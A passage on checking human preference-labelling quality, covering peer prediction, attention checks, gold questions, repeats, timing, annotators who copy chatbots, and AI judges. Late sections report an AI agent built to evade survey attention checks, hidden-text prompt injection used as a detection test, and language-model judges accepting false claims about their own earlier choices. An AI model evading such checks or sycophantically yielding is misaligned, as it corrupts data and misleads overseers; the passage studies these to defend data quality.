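Applying this to comparisons raises two problems. The rule requires figures such as the 85% and the 45% in advance, and nobody knows them for two new responses from a language model. It was also designed mainly for people who have already used the product and only have to report their opinion, whereas annotators have to work to form one.

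Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, deal with both problems. Their rule gives two annotators a point for agreeing on a comparison and subtracts the agreement to expect from their general habits. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares of other comparisons on which each annotator chose the left-hand response, the reward is

$$\text{agreement (1 or 0)} - \big[f_1 f_2 + (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\big]$$

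The table applies this to pairs of annotators, assuming that the software places the responses at random.

| How both annotators choose | Actual agreement | Expected from habits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the left-hand response | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| By flipping a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Carefully, on pairs that split careful people 90 to 10 | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Carefully, on pairs that split careful people 60 to 40 | 52% | 50% | 0.02 |
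| Always the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The rule's strength is that neither always clicking on the same side nor guessing earns anything, as the first two rows show. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works hard and answers honestly, each annotator does best to do the same, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays better. But they assume that each question has a correct answer, and that people who make no effort learn nothing about it.

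That assumption fails in the last row because annotators who all use the length shortcut earn more than careful ones. Many annotators are likely to find the shortcut independently, so the rule could spread the bias.

A buyer can block the shortcut of always choosing the longer response by recording each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "left" or "right". Two annotators who both use that shortcut then have an expected agreement of 100% and earn nothing. This works only for shortcuts the buyer has thought of. If the buyer blocks only length, annotators can still agree by favoring bullet points or a confident tone.

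Another problem is that close pairs require much larger rewards. In the running example, careful reading costs 87.5 cents more per comparison than clicking. To cover this, a reward point has to be worth $2.73 on pairs that split careful people 90 to 10, and nearly $44 on pairs that split them 60 to 40. That $44 would then depend on whether one other person happened to agree. Even these amounts are enough only if the partner is careful. Anyone whose partner clicks at random can expect nothing from the rule, however carefully they read.

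Under the rule, honest people with minority tastes lose money. Suppose 80% of annotators consistently prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer short ones. Someone in the minority who answers honestly agrees with a random partner 20% of the time and earns −0.30 on average, compared with 0 for flipping a coin and 0.30 for pretending to share the majority's taste. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that honest people may be in the minority where there is no correct answer. This is normal for preference data, so the rule would pay people to hide the differences that the buyer wants to record.

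There is some evidence that people respond to such payments. Of the four performance-based schemes that Shaw, Horton and Chen tested, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers differed significantly from the control group. With so many schemes in the experiment, one significant result could be due to chance. In comparison tasks, a rise in agreement would not by itself show that annotators were reading more carefully.

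*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method that protects minority views. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. Answers score highest when they are more common than people predicted. If 20% of annotators choose response B and the average prediction was 10%, B scores well even though most people chose A. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Annotators who prefer B will then predict more support for it than others do, so they can expect B to beat the average prediction and have no reason to pretend they prefer A.

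Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that Prelec's guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer each question, and preference datasets often have only a few labels per pair. His method also adds a second question to every comparison, and a tired annotator can guess at that too. The method is better suited to a small set of comparisons that hundreds of people judge, such as a survey of how tastes differ, than to most of the training data.

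## Checking effort while the labels come in

Bonuses and threats of removal work only if the buyer can tell which annotators are reading the responses. Checking during the project also lets the buyer fix a confusing instruction or talk to an annotator before most of the comparisons are done. The usual checks are attention checks, gold questions, expert review, repeated comparisons and response times. Each one misses some kind of low effort, so the combination a buyer chooses matters.

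### Attention checks

Survey researchers use two main types of attention check. An instructed item names the answer to choose, for example "completely disagree". An instructional manipulation check is a block of text containing an instruction to do something unusual, such as clicking the page title instead of answering the question below it.

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced the second type. Failure rates in its studies ranged from 14% among supervised students to 46% in an experiment with 213 people. Participants there imagined a friend offering to fetch them a cold soda on a hot beach and said how much they would pay for it. For some the soda came from a run-down grocery store, and for others from a fancy resort. Those who passed the check offered $2.05 for the grocery store's soda and $3.04 for the resort's. Those who failed offered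 $3.05 and $2.43, but their answers varied so widely that this reversal could easily be chance. Many of them seem to have missed the few words that differed, though the evidence is not conclusive, because the contrast between those who passed and those who failed was not statistically significant either.

In a second experiment, participants took the check first and repeated it until they passed. Fifty of the 144 failed on their first try. Once they had passed, they offered $1.10 more for the resort's soda, similar to the extra 94 cents offered by people who passed the first time. Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore recommend using the check early, to make careless participants careful instead of discarding them. The experiment had no group who failed and continued without a retry, so this conclusion depends on a comparison with the first experiment. But adding the check to the start of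 a labelling session takes little effort.

Later studies suggest that a failed check is not always a sign of carelessness. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, estimated that 61% of the people who failed their check did so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying, and more respondents passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check. A labelling team can give annotators such a reason in one sentence.

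Excluding people who fail attention checks also changes the makeup of the sample. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, put an instruction to click the panel's logo into the introduction to a question about Germany leaving the European Union. Attention varied with age, gender, education and device, so the researchers warn that removing inattentive respondents is likely to bias the sample. In preference data, removing them would change whose preferences the model learns. Attention also depended closely on the length of the text, which suggests that a check in a two-line prompt reveals little about how carefully an annotator reads a 600-word response.

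In *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys*, Gummer, Roßmann and Silber (2021) found that people who failed these checks also straightlined, hurried and contradicted themselves more often. However, removing them did not change the results of the researchers' main analyses. Some people's attentiveness also changed with the setting in which they took the survey, so passing a check in one session is weak evidence of attention in another. *Attention! Do We Really Need Attention Checks?* comes closer to labelling, because its 1,519 participants made the same kind of choice repeatedly. Those who passed a simple check behaved in meaningfully different ways from those who failed.

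Instructed items are less useful in comparisons than in surveys because a comparison has only two answers. Someone who never reads passes one item half the time, and five in a row 3% of the time. An annotator who guesses on 30% of comparisons passes each item with a probability of 0.85, and all five 44% of the time. If the instruction is to click something other than the two responses, guessing between them always fails, and the same annotator passes all five only 17% of the time. SurveyEngine's *The Science of Attention Checks* reports that many experts recommend spreading several checks through a survey and treating them as a scale, not as a single pass or fail.

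Adding more attention checks won't reliably catch weak satisficing, because an annotator who skims every response will usually notice an odd instruction and obey it, then pick the longer response in the next pair.

### Gold questions

A gold question looks like any other comparison, so skimming for odd instructions doesn't help. The difficulty is finding comparisons with a known answer when the labels are preferences. In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues use pairs on which almost every careful person would agree, and find them with an existing reward model:

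1. The reward model scores both responses in every unlabelled pair.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability $\hat p$ that the first response wins.
3. A program calculates the certainty of each pair as $2\,|\hat p-\tfrac12|$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a sure win.
4. The buyer takes the pairs with the highest certainty, and people can then remove any that look doubtful.

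The researchers tried this on six public preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model's choice matched the published label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

Their Prolific experiment with 90 people, mentioned earlier, compared two kinds of check. Participants judged which response was safer in each of nine pairs, two of which were checks. Half the participants saw the checks as ordinary-looking gold questions, and the other half saw the same two pairs with an added line identifying the item as an attention check and giving the response to select. The table gives participants' average accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

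| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed item | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking gold was better at separating good annotators from poor ones, as Liu and colleagues expected. But with only seven pairs per person, the larger difference is less than one pair each. The 4-point advantage would have a standard error of about 5 points even if half of each group had failed, which would make the comparison about as precise as possible.

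The advantage may also come from annotators' ideas of safety rather than their effort. Gold questions and ordinary pairs both depend on what a person considers safe, so someone with an unusual idea of safety would do badly on both. The instructed items could fail people who had read both responses. In the version the paper prints, one pair is about how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media, and the added line is an instruction to select the response that explains how. Someone who read both responses but missed that line would choose the safer one and fail.

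All nine pairs were clear-cut, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy on gold questions predicts care on close pairs. There is reason to doubt that it does. The reward model gave the two gold pairs a probability above 0.9999, which corresponds to a score gap of more than 9. Under the flatter-curve model, an annotator with only 0.3 of the normal sensitivity to quality would still get about 94% of such gold questions right. On a pair with a gap of 1, the same annotator would choose the better response 57% of the time, compared with 73% for a careful annotator.

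Harder gold items better distinguish careful annotators from insensitive ones. At a gap of 3, the careful annotator would be right 95% of the time and the insensitive one 71%. But careful annotators will sometimes fail these items, so the buyer has to judge annotators on a total score instead of a single miss.

Choosing gold questions with a reward model also passes on the model's biases. If the model favors length, the longer response will win in most of the pairs it is most certain about. If the longer response wins in 18 of 20 gold questions, an annotator who always picks it scores 90%, barely below a careful one. To prevent this, the buyer can select half the gold questions from pairs in which the reward model scores the shorter response much higher. These pairs are also more trustworthy, because the shorter response won despite the length bias.

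Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, but even a hundred give only a rough estimate of one annotator's effort rate. If careful annotators get 95% right and someone's true effort rate is 0.7, the estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.5 with ten gold questions and ±0.17 with a hundred.

### How annotators can spot the gold

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when the pool of gold questions is small, workers see the same ones again and flag them. In *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018), Checco, Bates and Demartini built a system to exploit this. Workers install a browser plug-in that shares information through a server, and the system infers which parts of a job are probably gold. In tests on data from a real platform, it still worked against various forms of random ordering and automatically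 generated gold questions.

Gold questions are especially easy to identify in preference projects that send each ordinary pair to only one annotator, because any pair that two annotators have both seen must be gold. In the running example, if all 100 annotators get the same 20 gold questions, two people comparing notes can identify all of them. If each person's 20 are drawn at random from a pool of 500, two people will share fewer than one on average, although ten people working together could each identify about six. A better defence is to send a good share of ordinary pairs to several annotators too, so that a shared pair is not necessarily gold. This also gives the buyer agreement rates.

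An annotator who can recognise gold questions can save effort by reading those and clicking through the rest. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini observed crowdworkers using a system that marked questions as gold. The workers spent longer on the marked questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. People who seek out such a tool to do less work may behave differently.

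Some buyers deliberately reveal which items are gold, so that workers get feedback on their answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* tested this on tasks where workers can take more or less care, such as marking objects in images. A test at the start combined with regular tests afterwards maintained quality significantly better than either did alone, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further. In comparison tasks, feedback also teaches annotators the buyer's taste, so it is safest to give it only on plain errors, such as choosing a response that ignores the prompt.

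### Expert review

In expert review, a senior annotator or researcher independently judges a sample of each annotator's comparisons. It requires no special questions, so annotators have nothing to spot. But close pairs barely distinguish careful annotators from careless ones.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels a reviewer needs in order to tell a fully attentive annotator from one whose effort rate is below some threshold. The reviewer can make two mistakes, accusing a good annotator or clearing a poor one. With $n$ reviewed labels, the probabilities of these mistakes add up to at least

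$$\tfrac12\,e^{-nD}$$

where $D$ measures how differently the two annotators choose on an average comparison. (Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The limit applies even to a reviewer who knows exactly how careful people would split on every pair.

Suppose the poor annotator has an effort rate of 0.8 and the reviewer wants the two probabilities to total no more than 10%. On pairs where careful people split 90 to 10, the good annotator chooses the favourite 90% of the time and the poor annotator chooses it 82% of the time. Then $D$ is 0.029, and the reviewer needs at least 55 labels. On pairs where careful people split 60 to 40, they choose it 60% and 58% of the time, $D$ is 0.0008, and the minimum is about 1,900 labels.

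Real datasets mix close pairs with pairs that have a clear winner. Liu and colleagues estimate that reducing the errors to a reasonable level takes 100 to 500 reviewed labels per annotator for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, in which most pairs are close. They estimate far fewer for a dataset from Skywork, in which most pairs have a clear winner.

These figures are optimistic, because a real expert doesn't know how careful people would split and can only give one more opinion. The chance that the expert and the annotator agree is again $(1+c\,\eta)/2$, where

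$$c = \text{average of } (2p-1)(2p_e-1)$$

and $p$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert choose response A. If both split 90 to 10 on every pair, $c$ is 0.64, and estimating an effort rate of 0.8 to within 0.1 takes about 690 reviewed labels. If both split 60 to 40, $c$ is 0.04 and it takes about 240,000.

In the running example, reviewing even 100 labels per annotator would require 10,000 expert judgements, half the number of labels the project is buying. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that budget could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

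Expert review is more practical for the dataset as a whole. If the typical split is 90 to 10, five labels from each of the 100 annotators are enough to estimate the average effort rate to within about 0.12. A reviewer can also read 30 comparisons from each of the few annotators who fail other checks, and may notice that an annotator misunderstood the instructions, which a score would not reveal.

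### Repeated comparisons

Repeated comparisons don't penalise an unusual taste. The formula given earlier for how often the two choices should agree follows from three cases. With probability $1-\eta$, the annotator is not paying attention and guesses, and the choices match half the time. With probability $\eta$, the annotator is paying attention. On a share $\delta$ of those comparisons the careful judgement is unstable, so the choices again match only half the time. On the rest they always match. Adding these up gives

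$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1-\eta}{2} + \eta\left[\frac{\delta}{2} + (1-\delta)\right] = \frac12 + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

To estimate effort, the buyer solves this for $\eta$:

$$\eta = \frac{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}{1-\delta}$$

Suppose an annotator gives the same answer on 85 of 100 repeats and $\delta$ is 0.1. The estimated effort rate is $0.70/0.90$, or 0.78. Sampling error in the agreement rate is about 0.07 either way. The formula more than doubles this error, to 0.16, so the true effort rate could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.93.

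The formula also assumes that an annotator who pays attention to a pair the first time does so the second time. That is plausible if people skip particular pairs, such as long ones. If attention comes and goes at random, the annotator has to be attentive both times for the choices to match reliably, and $\eta^2$ replaces $\eta$ in the formula. The same 85% then implies an effort rate of $\sqrt{0.78}$, or 0.88. The true rate is probably between 0.78 and 0.88.

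A bigger problem is that nobody knows $\delta$ in advance, and the same 85% could come entirely from unsettled views. One solution is to repeat both clear-cut and ordinary pairs. Careful judgements of clear-cut pairs should hardly ever change, so inconsistency there indicates inattention. Suppose an annotator repeats 90% of their choices on clear-cut pairs and 75% on ordinary ones. The 90% implies an effort rate of 0.8. If effort is the same on both kinds, the 75% then implies a $\delta$ of about 0.38, so most of this person's inconsistency on ordinary pairs comes from having no settled view. But effort may well be lower on ordinary pairs, and in that case this method overestimates $\delta$.

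Repeats reveal more per item than expert review whenever $1-\delta$ is larger than $c$. With a $\delta$ of 0.1, repeats reveal more even on pairs that split careful people 90 to 10. If $1-\delta$ were 0.36, the figure given earlier for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, expert review would reveal more on the 90-to-10 pairs but still much less on the 60-to-40 pairs.

Repeats cannot catch a consistent shortcut. An annotator who always picks the longer response will agree with themselves 100% of the time and look more reliable than careful colleagues. Swapping the sides exposes people who always click left, but no similar trick works for length, because the longer response is longer on either side.

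Memory can inflate the score too. An annotator who recognises a pair from an hour ago may click the same answer without rereading the pair. Leaving at least a day between the two showings makes this less likely, but a longer gap gives people more time to change their minds, which raises $\delta$.

### Response times and process data

Response times can be collected for every comparison without extra effort. Rettig and Blom found that speed and attention were strongly related in their survey, but that no fixed cutoff worked as a test by itself because it would classify fast readers as inattentive. Cutoffs have a further problem in comparisons, since quick choices are often right when one response is obviously bad.

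Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, expected people to choose faster when they had a strong preference, so they used response times to train reward models to recognise strong preferences. Their data came from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models. They compared times only within one annotator's work and between texts of similar length, but the times were still useless as a signal of preference strength. Agreement among the four people who had judged each pair worked much better, raising accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test by 3 points over standard training.

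Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's response times were less informative because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and justify their choice. Low effort may also have contributed. If some annotators choose quickly because they have strong preferences and others because they aren't reading, speed won't reliably indicate either. The study did not test whether response times reveal careless annotators, but it suggests recording the time taken to choose separately from the time spent on other questions.

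An annotator's pattern of times is better evidence of effort than any single time. At 240 words a minute, a pair totalling 200 words takes 50 seconds to read, and one totalling 1,000 words takes more than four minutes. Times should rise with length even for someone who reads fast or often skims. An annotator who spends 40 seconds on pairs of both lengths is probably not reading the long ones. This check won't identify people who leave the page open while they do something else if they wait longer on longer pairs.

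Besides time, survey software can record data such as the device used and mouse movements. For comparisons, it may be most useful to also record whether the annotator scrolled to the end of both responses, since someone who never scrolled down can't have read them. Eckman and colleagues caution that collecting such data raises privacy and ethical concerns, so the buyer should at least say what the software records.

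Timing is also useful for correcting people on the spot. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2017 survey experiment in which respondents who answered too fast saw a message about their speed. They slowed down and were no more likely to abandon the survey. The researchers suggest trying similar prompts in labelling, including for people who keep choosing the same option. However, annotators can slow down without reading. If they learn that the message appears after choices made in under 20 seconds, they can wait 21 seconds before choosing.

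### A checking plan for 20,000 labels

In the running example, the following plan adds 40 comparisons to the 200 that each of the 100 annotators labels. At four minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, the added comparisons cost about $4,000, on top of $20,000 for the original 200.

- **First session:** one attention check that asks for an unusual click, with a sentence explaining why it is there. Anyone who misses it sees the page again.
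- **Gold:** 20 questions per person, spread over all sessions and chosen from a pool of several hundred. The shorter response is better in half of them, and some are only moderately easy.
- **Repeats:** 20 per person, with the sides swapped and at least a day after the first showing. Half are clear-cut pairs.
- **Timing:** a record of every choice, and a message when someone chooses far too fast to have read the pair.
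- **Expert review:** five ordinary comparisons from each annotator, plus about 30 from anyone who fails another check.

The buyer looks into any annotator who gets fewer than 16 gold questions right or repeats fewer than 16 choices. The table shows how often this would happen to different kinds of annotator if careful people got 95% of gold questions right and repeated 95% of their choices, and if annotators paid the same attention to a pair both times they saw it.

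| Annotator | Fails gold | Fails repeats | Fails at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Careful, but agrees with only 85% of the gold answers | 17% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Guesses on 30% of comparisons | 31% | 31% | 52% |
| Guesses on half | 68% | 68% | 90% |
| Guesses on all | 99% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Always clicks left | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 0% | 100% |
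| Picks the longer response on 30% of comparisons | 30% | Under 0.1% | 30% |

An annotator who fails both checks is probably not paying attention. One who fails only the gold questions may have different taste or be using a shortcut, and the balanced gold questions can distinguish the two. An annotator who always picks the longer response gets all ten questions right where the longer response is better and all ten wrong where the shorter one is better. Unusual taste is unlikely to produce such a clean split.

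The plan is much worse at catching annotators who are inattentive only some of the time. It misses about half of those who guess on 30% of comparisons, and 70% of those who use the length shortcut at the same rate. Checking a second batch of 200 comparisons in the same way would raise the share of these part-time guessers who fail at least once from 52% to 77%.

The same checks are quite precise for the dataset as a whole. Together the annotators answer 2,000 gold questions, enough to estimate an average effort rate of 0.7 to within about 0.04. If they all used the length shortcut on 30% of comparisons, they would get about 97% of the gold questions right when the longer response was better and 67% when the shorter one was. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the buyer would almost certainly notice this gap, even though most of the annotators would have passed individually. The margin of 0.04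 assumes that careful people get 95% right, which the buyer can test by first giving the gold questions to a few trusted colleagues. The estimate also covers only effort on gold questions, which are easier than most of the comparisons, so average effort on the other labels is probably lower.

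## Annotators who let an AI system do the work

An annotator can paste a prompt and its two responses into a chatbot, ask which response is better, and click on its choice. This takes little more effort than guessing and is much harder to catch, because language models choose between responses fairly well. Suppose a model gets 95% of gold questions right and repeats 95% of its choices. Under the checking plan for the running example, an annotator who always copies that model would fail a check 0.5% of the time, the same as an annotator who reads everything. If the project asks for written reasons, the chatbot can supply those too.

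In the shortcut model, the annotator's rule is to choose whatever the AI chooses. Suppose the AI's choice differs from careful judgement on a quarter of pairs. If the annotators in the running example copied it on the 6,000 comparisons they didn't judge carefully, about 1,500 labels would be wrong, a flip rate of 7.5%. This is half the rate that coin flips would produce.

Annotators who use the same model make the same mistakes. If three annotators label each pair and each is independently wrong a quarter of the time, their majority is wrong on about 16% of pairs. If all three copy one model that is also wrong a quarter of the time, the majority is wrong on 25%, and their perfect agreement makes the labels look unusually reliable. The buyer has also paid human rates for labels it could have got from the model for much less.

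### How common it is

Veselovsky and colleagues made the first measurement within months of ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they had MTurk workers summarise abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that workers had produced 33% to 46% of the summaries with AI help. A follow-up on Prolific that July, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about a third. Summarising is easy to hand to AI because workers can paste the whole task into a chatbot, as they can with comparisons.

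Later estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Zulkey (2024) reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions, but that includes anyone who had done so even once. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they probably hadn't typed. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so a buyer who kept only the top scorers would keep many of them. That summer, *A Penny for Your Prompts* found signs of AI in the written answers of under 10% of Prolific participants and over 80% of MTurk participants.

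Copying and pasting alone is a poor measure of AI use. The preprint *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) described up to 45% of submissions in its authors' own studies as evidently AI-mediated. The later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, gives 45% as the share of pilot study participants who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open question. When workers in the 2023 Prolific study had copied text, the program attributed only 55% of their summaries to AI.

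An AI agent can also complete a whole survey on its own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that kept to an invented demographic profile, paused as if reading, and made typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. Westwood acknowledged that nobody had precisely measured how often such agents take real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that passing a survey's checks is far easier than keeping up an account on a platform that tracks its members' identity and behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

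*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka et al., 2026) has the best evidence on agents because it also tested 211 people who took the survey in person. Of those people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 9% to 20% on the other five platforms, and 41% on MTurk. A preprint that Prolific funded flagged fewer responses, under 1% from twelve companies and about 16% from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The preprint's lead author thinks that even those came mostly from old-fashioned scripted bots, since their answers were poor and chatbots do well on the same survey. Westwood replied that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific has not released its detector.

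None of these studies measured AI use in comparisons. The low rates for agents are only partly reassuring, because an annotator can operate the page in person and ask a chatbot only for the judgement. Zhang and colleagues note that their tests may miss people who use AI to help with their own answers. However, AI saves minutes on a written answer, while an annotator who only has to click can guess faster than they can paste the task into a chatbot. Copying an AI's answer becomes worthwhile when gold questions or bonuses give annotators a reason not to guess, so stricter checks could lead some of those who now guess to use AI instead.

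### Reports from commercial projects

Journalists have found undisclosed AI use among people who train commercial models. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

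According to one document, reviewers of contractors' work were not to use AI detectors because "they are not reliable". They were to look at the overall pattern, including repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and not to tell contractors what had made them suspicious. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that when it confirms that contractors have done so, "we immediately remove them from the project". OpenAI declined to comment, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

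A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described paying no attention and choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst response. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and a simple calculation supports this. If one annotator in 100 always picks the worse response, the flip rate rises by one percentage point and the developer needs about 4% more labels to compensate. Gold questions would also expose that annotator quickly, unlike one who copies an AI.

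An earlier case involved Scale AI, which supplied Google with training data. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine, which drew on internal documents and former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to a programme meant for subject experts submitted large amounts of what the documents called spam, including gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager said Scale once assigned 800 spammers to one team. Some people the company caught came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were advised to screen work with ZeroGPT, the kind of detector OpenAI's reviewers were later told to avoid.

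Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because the contractors described what people submitted, while Scale was describing the data Google received.

These reports show that undisclosed AI use happens on major projects and that employers dismiss people for it, but they don't show how common it is. A contractor's remark that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 20%. Dismissals count only the people whom reviewers caught, and reviewers look mostly for signs in written work, so someone who copies an AI's choice and writes nothing may never be counted. Some dismissals are also mistakes. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reported that leaked spreadsheets marked some workers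 as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

If honest people online fail the tests by Zhang and colleagues as often as people did in person, and the tests catch every agent, the survey results imply that nearly 40% of those who fail on Prolific are honest, compared with under 4% on MTurk. A failed test is therefore much weaker grounds for dismissal on a platform where cheating is rare.

### Detecting copied choices

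Detection has to rely on how the annotator used the page or on patterns across many choices, because a click has no writing style to examine. The most effective test in the study by Zhang and colleagues measured typing behaviour, including speed, evenness and whether people pasted text. It flagged every fully autonomous commercial agent and nobody in the in-person group. A labelling team could collect typing data by occasionally requiring annotators to type a short reason for their choice. This would miss an annotator who copies the AI's choice and then types a sentence of their own.

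Another of their tests used transparent text, invisible to people but readable by an AI agent, that instructed the agent to give an unlikely answer. In a comparison, the hidden instruction could be to choose the plainly worse response. An annotator who copied the whole page into a chatbot might then make a mistake that no reader would, but a screenshot wouldn't capture the hidden text. Teams should vary their tests. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance evaded every test it tried to, although it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

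Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a form of peer prediction that needs neither text nor an answer key. The buyer has a language model label some of the same items, then checks whether annotators' answers are related in ways that the AI's labels don't explain. Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer prediction rule, which takes how often two people agree and subtracts the agreement expected from their habits alone, can illustrate the idea.

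Among the pairs on which the AI chose the left-hand response, two annotators who copy it always choose left. Their actual and expected agreement are both 100%, so they earn nothing. If careful people split 90 to 10 on every pair and the AI sides with the majority on 75% of pairs, careful annotators choose left on 70% of the pairs in this group, which gives an expected agreement of 58%. They actually agree on 82%, so they earn the difference, 0.24, compared with 0.32 before the buyer took the AI's labels into account.

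The method works best if the buyer's model resembles the one that annotators use. Two annotators who copy a different chatbot will share some of its quirks, and their agreement will look like independent human judgement. A careful annotator whose preferences match those of the buyer's model will look like a copier.

Preventing AI use is easier than detecting it, but it may not improve the labels. When *A Penny for Your Prompts* disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, data quality fell, and participants without an easy way to use AI may have gone back to answering carelessly. On Prolific, none of the 50 people who were asked to avoid AI showed signs of using it, compared with at most four of the 50 who weren't asked. That difference could be chance, but asking takes almost no effort. Later work by Veselovsky and colleagues found that up to 24% of workers on summarising tasks used AI even after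 being asked not to.

### Correcting an AI's suggested labels

Some projects use AI help openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used people and AI to build preference data, gave its human annotators a guideline that mentioned using language models and web search. More commonly, an AI suggests each label and an annotator accepts or corrects it. This can save a lot of time, but accepting a suggestion takes less effort than checking it.

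Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this arrangement with 2,784 people on Prolific. Participants saw ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves. They scored answers for only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

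Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As satisficing theory predicts, they rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. That advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Both scores are low, since someone who rejected all seven suggestions without looking would have scored 57%.

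The kind of error mattered far more than the extra work:

| Error in the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong. Participants sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, because they let fewer errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest that most people were already trying hard and that the difficult tables were too hard for them. Every group received suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt.

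Comparisons probably resemble the last row of the table most closely, because the annotator has to apply a standard rather than look up a figure. They also have no answer key, so a buyer can't count how many bad suggestions got through, and agreement between annotators is misleading when they have all seen the same suggestion. A buyer can measure the influence of suggestions with a control group, as in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), where some annotators labelled the same texts without AI help. If annotators who saw the AI's choice pick it much more often than those who didn't, they are deferring to it. Asking annotators to choose before they see the suggestion would reduce this, but would lose most of the time saved.

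### AI judges instead of annotators

If annotators are going to copy an AI, a developer might as well use the AI openly. An AI judge doesn't get bored or have a reason to hurry. But when one judge labels all 20,000 comparisons, its tastes and errors can affect the whole dataset, as a single annotator's would. Technical faults can spread just as widely. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the AI-labelled dataset mentioned earlier. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release.

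Wu also gave fifteen language models a version of the choice-swapping test. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. The next message stated in a calm tone that the model had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. These rates can't be compared with the human participants' result because the models' input still included both responses and their own explanation.

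That explanation mattered for some models. When Wu had the models state only their choice at first, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. It had apparently been checking the statement against its own earlier words rather than the responses. Six models almost always caught the error either way.

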